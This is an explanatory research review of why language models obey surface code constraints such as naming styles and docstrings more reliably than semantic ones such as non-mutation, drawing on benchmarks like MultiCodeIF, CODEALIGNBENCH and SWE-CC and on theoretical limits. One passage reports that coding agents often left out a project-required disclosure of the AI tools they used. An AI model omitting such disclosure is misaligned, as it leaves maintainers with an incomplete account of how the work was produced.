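# Why language models obey surface code constraints more reliably than semantic ones

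## What are surface and semantic code constraints?

Developers now leave much of their coding to large language models. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor take on whole tasks, reading a project's files, running commands and making the edits themselves. Developers who hand over a task usually care about more than whether the result works. The project may have a naming style, a library it avoids, or a rule that functions must not modify their arguments. A constraint is an instruction of this kind about how code must be written or behave, in addition to the requirement that it work.

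A reader can check whether code meets a surface constraint from its text or its syntax tree (the nested structure of statements and expressions that a parser builds from the text), without working out what the code does. Whether code meets a semantic constraint depends on what it does when it runs, or on its purpose and design. Developers often report that models obey surface constraints more reliably.

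Whether a rule is a surface or semantic constraint depends on how it is checked, and the motive behind it can mislead. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, collected rules such as "code in pgqueuer/core/ must not import from pgqueuer/adapters/". The motive is architectural, but this is a surface constraint because a program can check it by listing the import statements in the text. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, takes a semantic constraint from the instruction file of Microsoft's editor VS Code, which says that a component must not use another component's storage keys to change that component, and must go through a proper interface instead. Checking this rule requires knowing which component owns which key and why the code uses it.

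### A running example

Suppose a developer asks for a Python function that processes a list of orders, charging each customer and returning the receipts. With no further instruction, a model might plausibly write this, where `payments` stands for the shop's payment service:

```python
def process_orders(orders):
    """Charge every order and return the receipts."""
    receipts = []
    for order in orders:
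        order_total = sum(item["price"] for item in order["items"])
        payments.charge(order["customer"], order_total)
        receipts.append({"order": order["id"], "total": order_total})
    return receipts
```

Now add four constraints:

- Every function has a docstring, the short description in quotation marks under the function's first line.
- Names use camelCase, as in `orderTotal`.
- The function does not mutate its input, meaning that the list of orders is the same after the call as before it.
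- Calling the function twice on the same order leaves the same result as calling it once.

The code has its docstring. It fails on camelCase because models have learned the Python convention of writing names like `order_total`. It leaves the orders unchanged, but `order["status"] = "paid"` would be a natural line to add, and it would change them without breaking the function. The code fails more seriously on the repeated call, because running it again after a network error would charge every customer twice. To prevent that, the function needs a record of the orders that have already gone through.

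A model's default idiom is the way it writes something when no instruction tells it otherwise. An opposed constraint requires the model to depart from that idiom; Tang (2026), in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, uses the label "counter-intuitive" for much the same thing. An experimenter can test whether a constraint is opposed by asking for the function many times without stating the rule and measuring how often the code complies anyway, which is the uninstructed rate. For the four constraints here, this rate is likely to be high for the docstring, close to zero for camelCase, fairly high for non-mutation and low for the repeated call, but these are assumptions of the example, and the rates could differ for another model or task.

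### Where the rules come from

A developer can type a constraint into the prompt along with the task. Rules that should hold in every task can go in a project's instruction files. The two common ones are AGENTS.md, an open format that several agents read, and CLAUDE.md, used by Anthropic's Claude Code. A rule can also go in the system prompt, the standing text that precedes a conversation. Because rules can appear in different places, *Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, varies where it puts them.

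The model receives all of this as text, and loading a rule does not enforce it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a rules file without a path restriction loads at launch, while one restricted to certain paths loads only when Claude touches a matching file. The distance between a rule and the code it governs therefore varies from session to session. If a user's rule and a project's rule conflict, Claude may follow either one.

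In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) found that 26.3% of 22,854 popular and recently active GitHub repositories had an AGENTS.md or a CLAUDE.md in their top folder in October 2026. Among the 89 repositories with the most stars, the share was 59.6%. Zarzycki treated a repository's two files as one instruction set and used language models to split the sets into single statements and classify them. At least one rule appeared in 98.2% of the sets, and rules made up 52.6% of the statements in the average repository. The other statements were descriptions of the project and references such as commands. The median set was 818 words long.

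By subject, 74.4% of the sets had a rule on code conventions and quality, 72.6% on building and delivery, 67.3% on how the agent should work, 61.7% on documentation, 60.2% on testing and 58.0% on version control and collaboration. This ranking is less reliable than the total. Zarzycki classified 60 statements by hand before seeing the models' answers. He agreed with the models on whether a statement was a rule or a description in 82–83% of cases (excluding references), but on its subject area in only 43–50%. *Agent READMEs* (2025), an earlier study with a different sample, found architecture in 68.1% of 2,303 files, so these files often cover design as well as formatting.

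None of these categories separates surface from semantic constraints, since "code conventions and quality" can include both. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct count. The study collected 7,310 rules from 83 projects built in editors with an integrated model. For 1,077 rules that developers had added or changed, three language models judged whether a simple script could verify the rule without error. Rules were excluded if checking them required running the program, tracing complex control flow or interpreting intent, so the test is close to the definition of a surface constraint. All three models agreed that a script could verify 275 of the rules, about a quarter.

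That is probably a low estimate, because disagreement from one model was enough to exclude a rule. It also seems inconsistent with another finding by Cai and colleagues, that rule files consist mostly of low-level workflow and formatting rules even though developers rate architectural constraints as highly important. The mismatch may arise partly because a workflow rule, such as "run the tests before committing", is simple but leaves no trace in the code. By contrast, only 93 of the 788 checks that Sharma's system derived from the instruction files of twelve projects needed a judgement about design that no program could make. But he had a model generate those files, partly from the projects' existing settings for automatic style checkers, which favours rules that a program can check. The share of surface constraints in ordinary use remains uncertain, and it depends on whether one counts rules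 about commands and files as well as code.

### How a model writes code

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; `order_total` may take two or three. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the surrounding software picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. The model cannot remove a token while it is generating a text. An agent can edit the file later, and many current models write out some reasoning before the code, but models also generate the edits and the reasoning one token at a time.

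The model uses attention to compute the probabilities. For each position, it assigns the text so far weights that add up to one, and draws information from earlier tokens in proportion to these weights. A rule in CLAUDE.md can influence a variable name thousands of tokens later only through attention, either directly or through the text in between.

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text that includes public code, so common ways of writing code become probable. Default idioms such as Python's `order_total` style come from this stage. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model's outputs are scored and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. When the scorer is a verifier, a program that decides whether an output meets a requirement, the method is called reinforcement learning with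 verifiable rewards.

### How researchers score a constraint

The compliance rate is the number of times the output obeys a constraint divided by the number of opportunities to obey it. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as an opportunity. The function above defines six names: `process_orders`, `orders`, `receipts`, `order`, `order_total` and `item`. Four of them are single words, which look the same in camelCase and in Python's usual style. A model that ignored the instruction completely therefore gets 67% if the scorer counts all six names, but 0% if it counts only names of two or more words.

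Careful studies therefore allow a third verdict. *Harness-IF* marks each rule as pass, fail or not applicable. Cai and colleagues discarded 80 of 240 rules because the code changes either before or after the rule was introduced or revised offered nothing to check. They also scored only newly added lines, which is sensible because Ghimire and Damian found that 33 of 184 import rules were already broken on the day they were written, usually by older code. Other studies use coarser units. Tang scores each output on six constraints and takes the average, so a file with one badly named variable and a file with twenty count the same.

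Checking code against a rule takes the least computation when it uses a pattern match or a syntax-tree query. For the docstring rule, a short program visits every function in the tree and checks whether its first statement is a string. For camelCase, it collects the names and compares each with a pattern. Such checks are fast and give the same answer every time, but someone first has to translate the English rule into a program, which can introduce errors. When human annotators reviewed 384 violations that Sharma's generated checks had reported in existing code, they confirmed about 83%.

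Checking that the function doesn't mutate its input requires running a test. A syntax-tree query would catch `order["status"] = "paid"`, but would miss the same change made in a helper function. The test copies the list of orders, calls the function and compares the list with the copy. To check that the function is safe to repeat, another test replaces the payment service with a dummy that counts charges, calls the function twice and checks that each order was charged exactly once. Each test covers only one function and the inputs its author thought of, so a project-wide rule that every operation must be safe to repeat would need a new test for each operation.

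Where no verifier exists, researchers use a judge model, which is a language model that reads the rule and the code and decides whether the code complies. This works for almost any rule, but the judge's errors are hard to see. In Sharma's review of the 384 reported violations, a judge model agreed with the human annotators in 85% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.61 (a measure that discounts agreement by chance, on which 1 is perfect). He let judge models issue warnings but not block edits. When programs score the surface constraints and a judge scores the semantic ones, a strict or lenient judge can widen or narrow the measured gap without any change in the code.

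### Three distinctions that usually travel together

The four constraints differ in more than form against meaning.

| Constraint | Kind | Model's default | Way to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring in every function | surface | usually complies | syntax-tree query |
| camelCase names | surface | opposed | pattern match on names |
| Do not mutate the input | semantic | often complies | test that compares the input before and after |
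| Same result if called twice | semantic | seldom complies | test written for this function, otherwise a judge model |

The docstring rule and the repeated-call rule are opposites in every column. If a model obeys only the docstring rule, the result fits three explanations: the rule concerns form, the model would have written the docstring anyway, or a docstring is easy to check and training has rewarded it. Pairs like this one may explain much of the everyday impression that models are good at surface rules, because formatting rules in instruction files often restate what most public code already does, and many style checkers cover them.

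The two middle rows are more useful for separating the effect of form from the effect of the model's defaults. The camelCase constraint concerns form and is trivial to check, but it runs against the default. The non-mutation constraint concerns behaviour, but the model often satisfies it unasked. If form determines compliance, the model should follow the camelCase constraint more often, and if defaults determine it, the model should follow the non-mutation constraint more often.

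How easily a benchmark can check a constraint is also not a reliable guide to whether the constraint is surface or semantic. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) sorts coding constraints into 27 types and uses rule-based programs to score 16 of them and a judge model to score the other 11. Most of these assignments follow the line between surface and semantic, but some don't. The judge model scores the requirement that variables "be declared at the top of a function", even though this is visible in the text. Limiting a list to 100 elements is scored by a program, even though compliance can depend on what happens when the code runs.

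Four explanations for the reported gap draw on these differences. The first is token-local checkability. A violation of a surface constraint is recognisable from the next token and a short stretch of code before it, so the model can avoid it while writing. The second is that training gives the model a habit of using its default idiom, so compliance depends on whether a constraint agrees with that idiom. Reinforcement learning may also have strengthened compliance with constraints that a program can check, most of which are surface constraints. Finally, attention dilution may contribute. As the surrounding text grows, a smaller share of the model's attention reaches the instruction, and compliance may suffer most for constraints that are not evident in the nearby code.

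## Do models really obey surface constraints more often?

Some published results support the developers' impression. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* introduced the MultiCodeIF benchmark in 2025. According to its abstract, compliance was above 70% for explicit constraints and below 40% for implicit or abstract ones. The scores for individual categories show a less clear pattern, though, and on other benchmarks the two kinds rank differently or differ little.

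### MultiCodeIF, category by category

MultiCodeIF has 2,021 tasks in 14 programming languages. GPT-4-Turbo wrote them from snippets of open-source code, and people checked them for clarity and correctness. Most of the tasks (1,526) carry a single constraint, so in those tasks a model can't fail one constraint because it was satisfying another. Among the nine categories of constraint, Environment covers the language, its version and the libraries, and Interface Specification covers parameters and return values. Scenario constraints require code suited to a setting, such as a programming contest. Code Context and Exemplar give the model existing code to use or imitate.

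Six models answered each single-constraint task once. Four were large models of their time: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. The other two, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B, are small enough to run on a laptop. The table gives compliance rates as percentages, and its second column shows whether a reader could check most of a category's constraints from the text of the code.

| Category | Mostly | Published average | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Mean of four large models | Mean of two small models |
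|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | surface | 73.6 | 74.8 | 76.9 | 67.9 |
| Coding Style | surface | 51.8 | 58.8 | 57.9 | 44.0 |
| Data Structure | surface | 49.3 | 50.3 | 53.2 | 43.3 |
| Interface Specification | surface | 46.8 | 51.7 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Algorithm | semantic | 54.7 | 63.0 | 64.4 | 42.7 |
| Scenario | semantic | 52.3 | 71.7 | 64.0 | 30.0 |
| Code Quality | semantic | 33.0 | 67.0 | 46.3 | 3.5 |
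| Code Context | mixed | 71.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 60.9 |
| Exemplar | mixed | 58.8 | 75.4 | 70.8 | 40.0 |

Environment has the highest published average and Code Quality the lowest, as the abstract suggests. The order in between fits the abstract less well. Models did better on Algorithm, where a typical constraint requires dynamic programming or constant memory, than on Coding Style, where it requires snake_case names or tab indentation. They scored lower still on Data Structure and Interface Specification, although those constraints are mostly visible in the text. Code Context, which averaged 71.3%, is classified as implicit in the benchmark's own taxonomy.

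The published averages are supposed to cover all six models, but most of them match the individual scores only if DeepSeek-R1 is left out. Including it raises the Algorithm average to 57.2% and the Coding Style average to 53.2%, so Algorithm still ranks higher.

The average for Code Quality is low largely because the two small models scored 5% and 2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67.0% there, well above its 58.8% on Coding Style. Across the benchmark, the gap between surface and semantic categories is wide for the small models and, on average, almost absent for the large ones. With each category weighted equally, the small models average 49% on the four surface categories and 25% on the three semantic ones, while the four large models average 60% and 58%. Among the large models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averages eight points higher on the semantic categories than on the surface ones, and DeepSeek-R1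 averages eleven points lower.

Another headline result in MultiCodeIF is that GPT-4o's success rate on Data Structure constraints fell from 54.5% to 18.8% as the number of constraints in a task rose from one to four. An output counted as a success only if it met every constraint. The share of individual constraints that GPT-4o met fell much less, from 54.5% to 42.4%, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet it fell from 50.3% to 43.9%. Most of the drop in GPT-4o's success rate therefore comes from the all-or-nothing scoring. A model that met each of four constraints 42.4% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all four only 3% of the time, so 18.8% is better than independence would predict. MultiCodeIF reports this experiment for only one category, so we can't tell from it whether extra constraints hurt semantic compliance more than surface compliance.

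### Large differences within each kind

If models found surface constraints easy in general, they should score high throughout a benchmark made up of them. *CodeIF* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is close to such a benchmark. It tests 35 models on 1,200 tasks in Java, Python, Go and C++, with about 13 constraints per task. Nearly all of its 50 constraint templates are surface constraints, such as using a while loop, keeping lines under a given length or naming variables in a given style.

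DeepSeek-V3 met the largest share of these constraints, 82%, ranging from 73% for rules about loops, conditionals and data structures to 88% for rules about interfaces. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the stricter measure, but it met every constraint in only 44% of tasks. Yan and colleagues also report that models repeatedly ignored limits on line length, wrote variable names in lower case or with underscores when the instruction asked for PascalCase (`CurrentPower`), and used `if` statements when told to avoid them. The paper gives no rates for these failures, but the last two involve surface constraints that probably conflict with what a model would write by default.

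*CIFE* (Gunnu, Guttula and Patel, 2025) puts more weight on what code does. It has 1,000 Python tasks with about seven constraints each, in 13 categories. The 14 models tested did relatively well on input and output handling and on error handling, and worst on security, privacy and optimisation. All of these categories are largely semantic, so the contrast the paper highlights is between different types of semantic constraint. The easier categories include rules such as leaving out any combination that contains the number 7, or returning 0 for an empty matrix. The harder ones include masking a password as the user types it and keeping to a stated time complexity.

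The abstract of *CIFE* reports that strong models reach over 90% partial adherence but only 39 to 66% strict adherence, which requires meeting every constraint in a task. But in the results table, the six models above 90% on the partial measure have strict scores from 58.6% to 84.0%, with OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scoring highest. Here too, the difference between partial and strict scores mostly reflects the number of constraints. GPT-4o met 92.4% of constraints. At that rate, it would meet all of seven independent constraints 58% of the time, and its strict score was 65.6%. A low strict score is therefore weak evidence that any particular kind of constraint is hard.

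### Instructions from working developers

The constraints in those benchmarks came largely from templates or from other language models. Mehralian, Shar and colleagues (2025), in *CODEALIGNBENCH*, started from developers. They showed 30 programmers pairs of correct solutions to the same problem, asked which one each programmer preferred, and asked for an instruction that would improve the other. From the answers they compiled 228 instructions and sorted them into three types:

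- Cosmetic instructions change readability or presentation, for example by asking for lowercase variable names.
- Structural instructions change the form of the implementation but keep its logic, for example by asking for list comprehensions.
- Semantic instructions change the algorithm, the performance or the correctness of the code.

Most cosmetic and structural instructions are surface constraints, but the categories don't match exactly. For example, avoiding duplicate code counts as structural but takes judgement, and avoiding recursion counts as semantic although recursion is often visible in the syntax tree.

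Ten models received each instruction in two ways. In the first, it came together with the programming problem. In the second, the model got the problem, a finished solution and the instruction to change it. Averaging the published scores over the ten models gives these compliance rates, with the up-front figure before the follow-up figure:

| Type | Python | Java | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic | 55% / 82% | 58% / 81% | 52% / 79% |
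| Structural | 74% / 86% | 66% / 80% | 69% / 88% |
| Semantic | 57% / 77% | 59% / 69% | 50% / 77% |

When the instruction is given up front, cosmetic and semantic compliance differ by only about two points in each language. Structural compliance is 7 to 19 points higher than both. Pooling the cosmetic and structural types gives surface constraints an advantage of 3 to 11 points over semantic ones, depending on the language. That advantage comes entirely from structural instructions, which tell the model to use or avoid a particular construct, and not from cosmetic instructions about naming and formatting, the usual examples of what models are supposed to be good at.

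The averages also combine models that behave differently. In Python, with the instruction up front, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 54% on cosmetic instructions and 40% on semantic ones, and GPT-4o scored 51% and 37%. GPT-5 did better on semantic instructions, scoring 77% against 55% on cosmetic ones. Each figure has a margin of error of about ten points, and GPT-5's lead on semantic instructions shrinks to eight points in JavaScript and two in Java. Even so, the stronger models in this comparison gained far more on semantic instructions than on cosmetic ones. MultiCodeIF similarly found a wide gap for small models and a narrow one for large models.

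Mehralian and colleagues paired an instruction with a problem only if it applied to code that a model had already written for that problem. For example, they used "Avoid recursion" only where the existing solution was recursive. This selection removes many cases in which a model would have complied without being told, which may be one reason compliance with cosmetic instructions looks so ordinary in their results.

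### How the scorer can create or hide a gap

All of these studies rely on judge models for some or all of their scores, and the effect of judge errors is easy to work out. Suppose that models truly obey a constraint in a share *c* of cases. The judge passes a share *s* of the compliant outputs and wrongly passes a share *f* of the violations. The measured compliance rate is then:

*c* × *s* + (1 − *c*) × *f*

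A judge that is right 87% of the time in both directions (*s* = 0.87, *f* = 0.13) turns a true rate of 90% into 80% and a true rate of 60% into 57%. If it scores both kinds of constraint, it shrinks a 30-point gap to 22. More commonly, a program scores the surface constraints and a judge scores the semantic ones, which is riskier. Suppose the program is exact and models obey surface constraints 80% of the time. A lenient judge that passes half of all violations would raise a true semantic rate of 60% to 80%, hiding the gap. A strict judge that rejects a quarter of compliant outputs would lower a true semantic rate of 80% to 60%, creating a false gap of 20 points.

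Error rates of this size are realistic. Mehralian and colleagues found that their judge, Claude Sonnet 4, matched human verdicts in 87% of cases, close to the 85% for the judge in Sharma's review. Their check covered only 30 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 95%. Yan and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge even for rules that a program could check exactly, such as the number of characters in a line, which language models count poorly. In *CIFE*, GPT-4o-mini both wrote new constraints and judged the outputs against them.

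*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for prose, is the clearest case of a probably lenient judge. It asked seven models for marketing emails, product reviews, FAQ entries and internal memos under as many as 20 constraints at a time. Scores on semantic constraints were nearly perfect, and every model got at least 99% on avoiding contradictions, having a clear purpose and keeping to a given tone. One formatting rule, which anyone can check at a glance, was that the body should consist of lists with dashes. Compliance with it ranged from 7% for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 66%. On these figures, models seem to follow semantic constraints more reliably than formatting ones.

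But programs scored the formatting rules, whereas GPT-4o-mini scored the semantic ones from 1 to 10, with 5 or above counting as a pass. Purpura and colleagues report agreement of 0.82 and 0.83 between this judge and two human annotators, who agreed with each other at 0.94. If these figures are shares of matching verdicts, and the checked sample resembled the rest, the judge's mistakes were mostly lenient. It passed 93 to 96% of each model's outputs, averaged over the eight rules it scored, which left at most seven failing verdicts in every hundred for people to overturn. At least ten of the 17 or 18 disagreements in every hundred must therefore have been passes that the annotators rejected. The true pass rates may be lower than reported but still high. Even by this judge's scores, models did worse on one semantic rule, substantiating every claim as instructed in only 78 to 93% of outputs.

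The judge in *CODEALIGNBENCH* also had more information in the follow-up setting. There it compared the code before and after the change, while in the up-front setting it saw only the final code. An instruction to use concise names or remove unnecessary comments is much easier to verify against an earlier version. This may explain part of the rise in cosmetic compliance, which in Python went from 55% in the up-front setting to 82% in the follow-up setting.

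### Rules the model would have followed anyway

Another likely reason for the near-perfect prose scores is that a model asked for a marketing email would rarely contradict itself or write without a clear purpose, even with no rule against it. A high compliance rate shows that an instruction had an effect only if models comply less often without the instruction, and most benchmarks don't measure how often they do.

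Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *CORRECT CODE, BROKEN CONTRIBUTIONS?*, come close to measuring whether recent agents obey surface constraints more often than semantic ones. Their benchmark, SWE-CC, consists of 823 rules from the contributor documentation of twelve open-source projects. Four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, worked on 500 real issues from these projects. Each model ran in two agent programs, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands.

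In one condition, the prompt gave the location of the documentation and told the agent to consult it. Agents retrieved any of the rules in only 12.6% of these runs, so compliance in this condition is close to what it would be without the rules. In the other condition, the rules were in a local file, which agents opened in 91.6% of runs. The table shows compliance under OpenHands, averaged over the four models.

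| Category | Example of a rule | Agent must find the rules | Rules in a local file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and framework style | Do not raise the bare `Exception` class | 84.2% | 85.9% |
| Specialised changes | Keep data files under about 100 kB | 72.8% | 69.3% |
| Tests and test style | Name test files in a fixed pattern | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Git and commit conventions | Write commit subjects in the past tense | 63.4% | 90.1% |
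| Documentation and docstrings | Give every public function a docstring | 62.2% | 62.6% |
| Code and quality | Pass the project's style checkers | 41.5% | 54.4% |
| Pull request and release metadata | Add a changelog entry | 39.6% | 58.9% |
| AI-assisted contributions | Disclose the AI tools used | 20.6% | 30.7% |

Models follow language-style rules at a high rate, but supplying the rules raised compliance by less than two points, and Dang and colleagues attribute the high rate to pretraining. Supplying the commit rules had a real effect, cutting violations by almost three quarters, from 36.6% to 9.9%. Compliance with docstring rules stayed at 62%, even though it had plenty of room to improve.

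Some of that stagnation may come from the checkers. Claude Opus 5 wrote them, human reviewers accepted 87.2% of a sample of 150, and 64% of all the checkers only approximate the rule they check. A rate of 86% could be close to the highest score possible with imperfect checkers.

Dang and colleagues kept only rules that a program can check, so SWE-CC has no real semantic constraints. It covers surface constraints and rules about the agent's process, such as running the tests before committing. Compliance with these rules ranges from 31% to 90% under OpenHands. That 59-point spread is far wider than the average gap between surface and semantic constraints in MultiCodeIF or CODEALIGNBENCH, so which surface constraints a benchmark includes can determine whether a gap appears.

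### Vague and difficult rules as a rival explanation

Semantic constraints in these benchmarks also tend to be vaguer or harder than the surface constraints, which might explain the gap without any of the four explanations introduced earlier. A model that gave every instruction full weight would still fail rules it lacked the skill to satisfy, and it would sometimes fail vague rules because it interpreted them differently from the judge.

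Vagueness differs from difficulty because a vague request, such as one for readable code, has no agreed threshold, so the measured rate depends heavily on how demanding the judge is. That may be why scores on vague semantic rules can be very low or very high. Qwen3-1.7B scored 2% on Code Quality in MultiCodeIF, while every model scored at least 99% on having a clear purpose in the prose benchmark. Both kinds of score are therefore hard to interpret. Surface constraints can be vague too. The cosmetic instructions in *CODEALIGNBENCH* include requests for concise names and for comments on complex logic, and models followed cosmetic instructions no better than semantic ones. They did better on structural instructions, which often name an exact construct, such as Python's `enumerate` function. The results in *CIFE* also fit this pattern, since its easier categories include semantic rules with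 a definite answer, such as what to return for an empty matrix.

A precise rule can still be hard to follow, though. A required time complexity is as definite as a naming convention, but the model has to find a better algorithm to comply, and optimisation was among the hardest categories in *CIFE*. For rules of this sort, coding skill ought to matter more than the tendency to follow instructions, and the gap should narrow as models improve, as it does in MultiCodeIF and *CODEALIGNBENCH*. The strong result for o3-mini in *CIFE* is also consistent with this, as is a smaller comparison in the same paper, where IBM's Granite 3.3 8B rose from 39.3% to 44.9% strict adherence in its reasoning version. But reasoning may also help by letting the model restate the rules before writing code, which could improve compliance with easy constraints too.

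### Could the model have complied?

Pointing out the broken rule and letting the model try again can separate inability from non-compliance. If the model then succeeds, it already had the skill. MultiCodeIF did this with its two best models over four rounds. After each failure, the model received the original task, its previous code and the constraint it had broken. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 63.0% to 71.2% after one round and 83.4% after four. GPT-4o rose from 62.1% to 70.6% and then 78.6%. By the end, Claude had repaired 55% of its initial failures and GPT-4o 44%.

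These shares probably overstate how often the models could have complied. Only failed outputs went back for another attempt, so a judge that sometimes passes bad code had four more chances to do so, and no success could become a failure. A model might also succeed on a second attempt by luck, and the experiment had no comparison group that tried again without feedback. Still, the eight-point improvement in the first round on tasks with a single constraint suggests that the models had the skill to avoid a fair number of the original failures.

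In the follow-up setting of *CODEALIGNBENCH*, the model starts from a finished solution and only has to apply the instruction. In Python, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's compliance rose from 54% to 79% on cosmetic instructions, but only from 40% to 53% on semantic ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 42% to 80% on cosmetic instructions and from 31% to 43% on semantic ones. Apparently, these two models could follow most cosmetic instructions once they had nothing else to do, but could not follow many of the semantic ones.

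By contrast, semantic compliance rose from 37% to 80% for GPT-4o and from 77% to 96% for GPT-5. These models must have been able to make most of the semantic changes they missed in the up-front setting, but they didn't make them while also solving the problem. GPT-5's cosmetic compliance reached only 79%. Inability is unlikely to be the reason, since naming and commenting are among the simplest things a programmer does. Vague instructions and judge error are more likely explanations.

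Several projects in SWE-CC require contributors to disclose the AI tools they used. The rule is explicit, and an agent can follow it in one sentence. Yet when the rules were in a local file, compliance with those on AI-assisted contributions was only 27% under mini-SWE-agent and 31% under OpenHands. Dang and colleagues note that the agents often left out the required disclosure. The agents may have lost track of the rule among many others, or never treated it as part of the job. Asking them to restate the rule afterwards would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the experiment didn't do this.

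### What size of gap do the data support?

Small and older models do obey surface constraints more often than semantic ones in the available benchmarks. The gap is about 24 points for the two small models in MultiCodeIF. In the Python tasks of *CODEALIGNBENCH*, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet show a 14-point gap between cosmetic and semantic instructions. Lack of skill probably explains much of the gap, but GPT-4o's recovery in the follow-up setting shows that it can't explain all of it. For the strongest models of 2025, the gap is small, and semantic compliance is higher on some measures. The gap's size in 2026 agents is unknown because SWE-CC leaves out rules that a program can't check.

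These results are all consistent with a narrower claim than the usual one, that models comply most reliably when a constraint specifies something definite, is within their ability and matches what they would have written anyway. Surface constraints often have all three properties. But this claim doesn't explain why a capable model follows one definite, easy surface rule and ignores another, as agents did with commit conventions and AI disclosures. It also doesn't explain why GPT-4o made a semantic change when that was its only task but neglected it when it also had a problem to solve, and any explanation of the gap has to account for both cases.

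## Does it help if a violation is visible at the token being written?

According to the first explanation, token-local checkability, a model can avoid a violation that is visible in the token it is about to write. When compliance depends on code that doesn't exist yet, the model has to choose a token without knowing how that code will turn out.

### How much code does it take to recognise a violation?

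The span of a constraint is the amount of code a reader needs to see to recognise a violation. Span measures how locally a constraint can be checked, and the constraints in the orders example have very different spans.

| Constraint | Where a violation shows | Code needed to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| camelCase names | At the underscore in `order_total` | The name itself, two or three tokens |
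| Docstring in every function | At the first token of the function's body | The function's first line |
| Do not mutate the input | At the `=` in `order["status"] = "paid"` | Everything back to the loop and the parameter list, plus any helper function that receives an order |
| Same result if called twice | At no single token, because the fault is a missing record of past charges | The whole function, and perhaps the payment service |

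In this example the surface constraints have short spans and the semantic ones have long spans, but this isn't always so. A limit of 300 lines per file is a surface constraint, but a file can't violate it before line 301, and recognising the violation then requires counting all the lines above.

### What the model would have to know

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, a method for steering a language model's output towards a chosen property, start from a formula for writing under a constraint C:

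*p*(next token | text so far, C) ∝ *p*(next token | text so far) × *p*(C | text so far, next token)

The left side is the probability a token should have when the finished code must satisfy C. The right side multiplies the model's ordinary probability for the token by the chance that the finished code satisfies C if the model writes this token and then continues as usual. The sign ∝ means the products must be rescaled to add up to one.

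Suppose the model has just written `order` as the start of a variable name. With invented numbers, the calculation for the camelCase rule looks like this:

| Next token | Ordinary probability | Chance of compliance | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `_total` | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| `Total` | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 | 75% |
| `Sum` | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 25% |

The token alone shows whether the chance of compliance is 0 or 1. Strictly speaking, the rule covers every name in the file, so a later name could still break it after `Total`. But that risk is about the same after `Sum`, so it nearly cancels out in the rescaling.

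Now suppose the constraint is not to mutate the input, and the model is about to start a new line after charging the customer:

| Next token | Ordinary probability | Chance of compliance | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `receipts` | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 80% |
| `order` | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 9% |
| `logger` | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 11% |

None of these tokens by itself determines whether the function changes its input. `order` could begin `order["status"] = "paid"`, which changes the input, or `order_id = order["id"]`, which doesn't. Even after `receipts`, a later line could change an order. The values 0.90 and 0.35 are averages over every way the function might continue, weighted by probability. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 50 tokens still to write, there are 10^250 possible continuations. Simple rules have the same problem. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of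 Language Models* (2025) points out that even computing the probability that a text ends in the word "love" requires summing over all the texts that do.

An estimate can still be useful. Yang and Klein trained small networks to estimate the chance of compliance and used them to complete couplets by Shakespeare. The second line had to have ten syllables in the right metre, rhyme with the first and end a sentence. GPT-2 Medium, an early language model, never managed this on 154 test lines. A version fine-tuned for the task succeeded 21% of the time, and the original model with the added estimates succeeded 44% of the time. In one case, the line had to rhyme with "fear". The system could have written "clear" after seven syllables, but it wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth.

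Current models learn to go directly from the instruction and the text so far to a set of probabilities, without explicitly doing this multiplication, and their training data includes many complete functions. The formula only shows how much more a model has to get right to follow the non-mutation rule than to follow the camelCase rule.

### What theory rules out

Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, distinguish rules that can be checked within a bounded stretch of text from rules that require a sum over future continuations. They prove that even a simple rule like "the text must be exactly this long" belongs to the second group. They construct a model that writes *m* random bits, then stops immediately if the bits solve a given logic puzzle and keeps writing otherwise. The probability that it stops there is the number of solutions divided by 2^*m*.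 Anyone who could compute that probability quickly for every such model could therefore quickly count the solutions to any such puzzle, which computer scientists believe is impossible.

Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) found a related limit in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*. Some sets of strings are easy to check once complete, but no ordinary model that writes token by token can produce exactly those strings unless its size grows extremely fast with their length. For example, if each string is a logic puzzle followed by its solution, the solution is quick to check, but the model has to commit to its first symbol before working out the rest. The result depends on a widely believed conjecture about hard problems, and more training data can't remove the limit. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves a similar result from the better-known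 assumption that P ≠ NP. Lin and colleagues also show that models with hidden intermediate variables escape the limit. Reasoning written before the code may help in a similar way, since it lets a model settle the design first.

Semantic constraints can be hard to check even in finished code. By Rice's theorem (1953), no program can decide for every program whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have it or none do. A general checker for "does not mutate its input" is therefore impossible.

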